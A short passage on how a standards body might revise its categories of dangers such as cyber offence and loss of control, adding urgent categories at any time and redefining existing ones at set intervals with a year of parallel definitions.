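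Adding a category for a danger that nobody counted before leaves earlier counts intact, but moving the boundary between cyber offence and loss of control changes the counts for both. A standards body could therefore add urgent dangers at any time and redefine existing categories only at regular intervals, using the old and new definitions side by side for a year. The chairs of the European chapter requested a similar mix of regular reviews and emergency updates.
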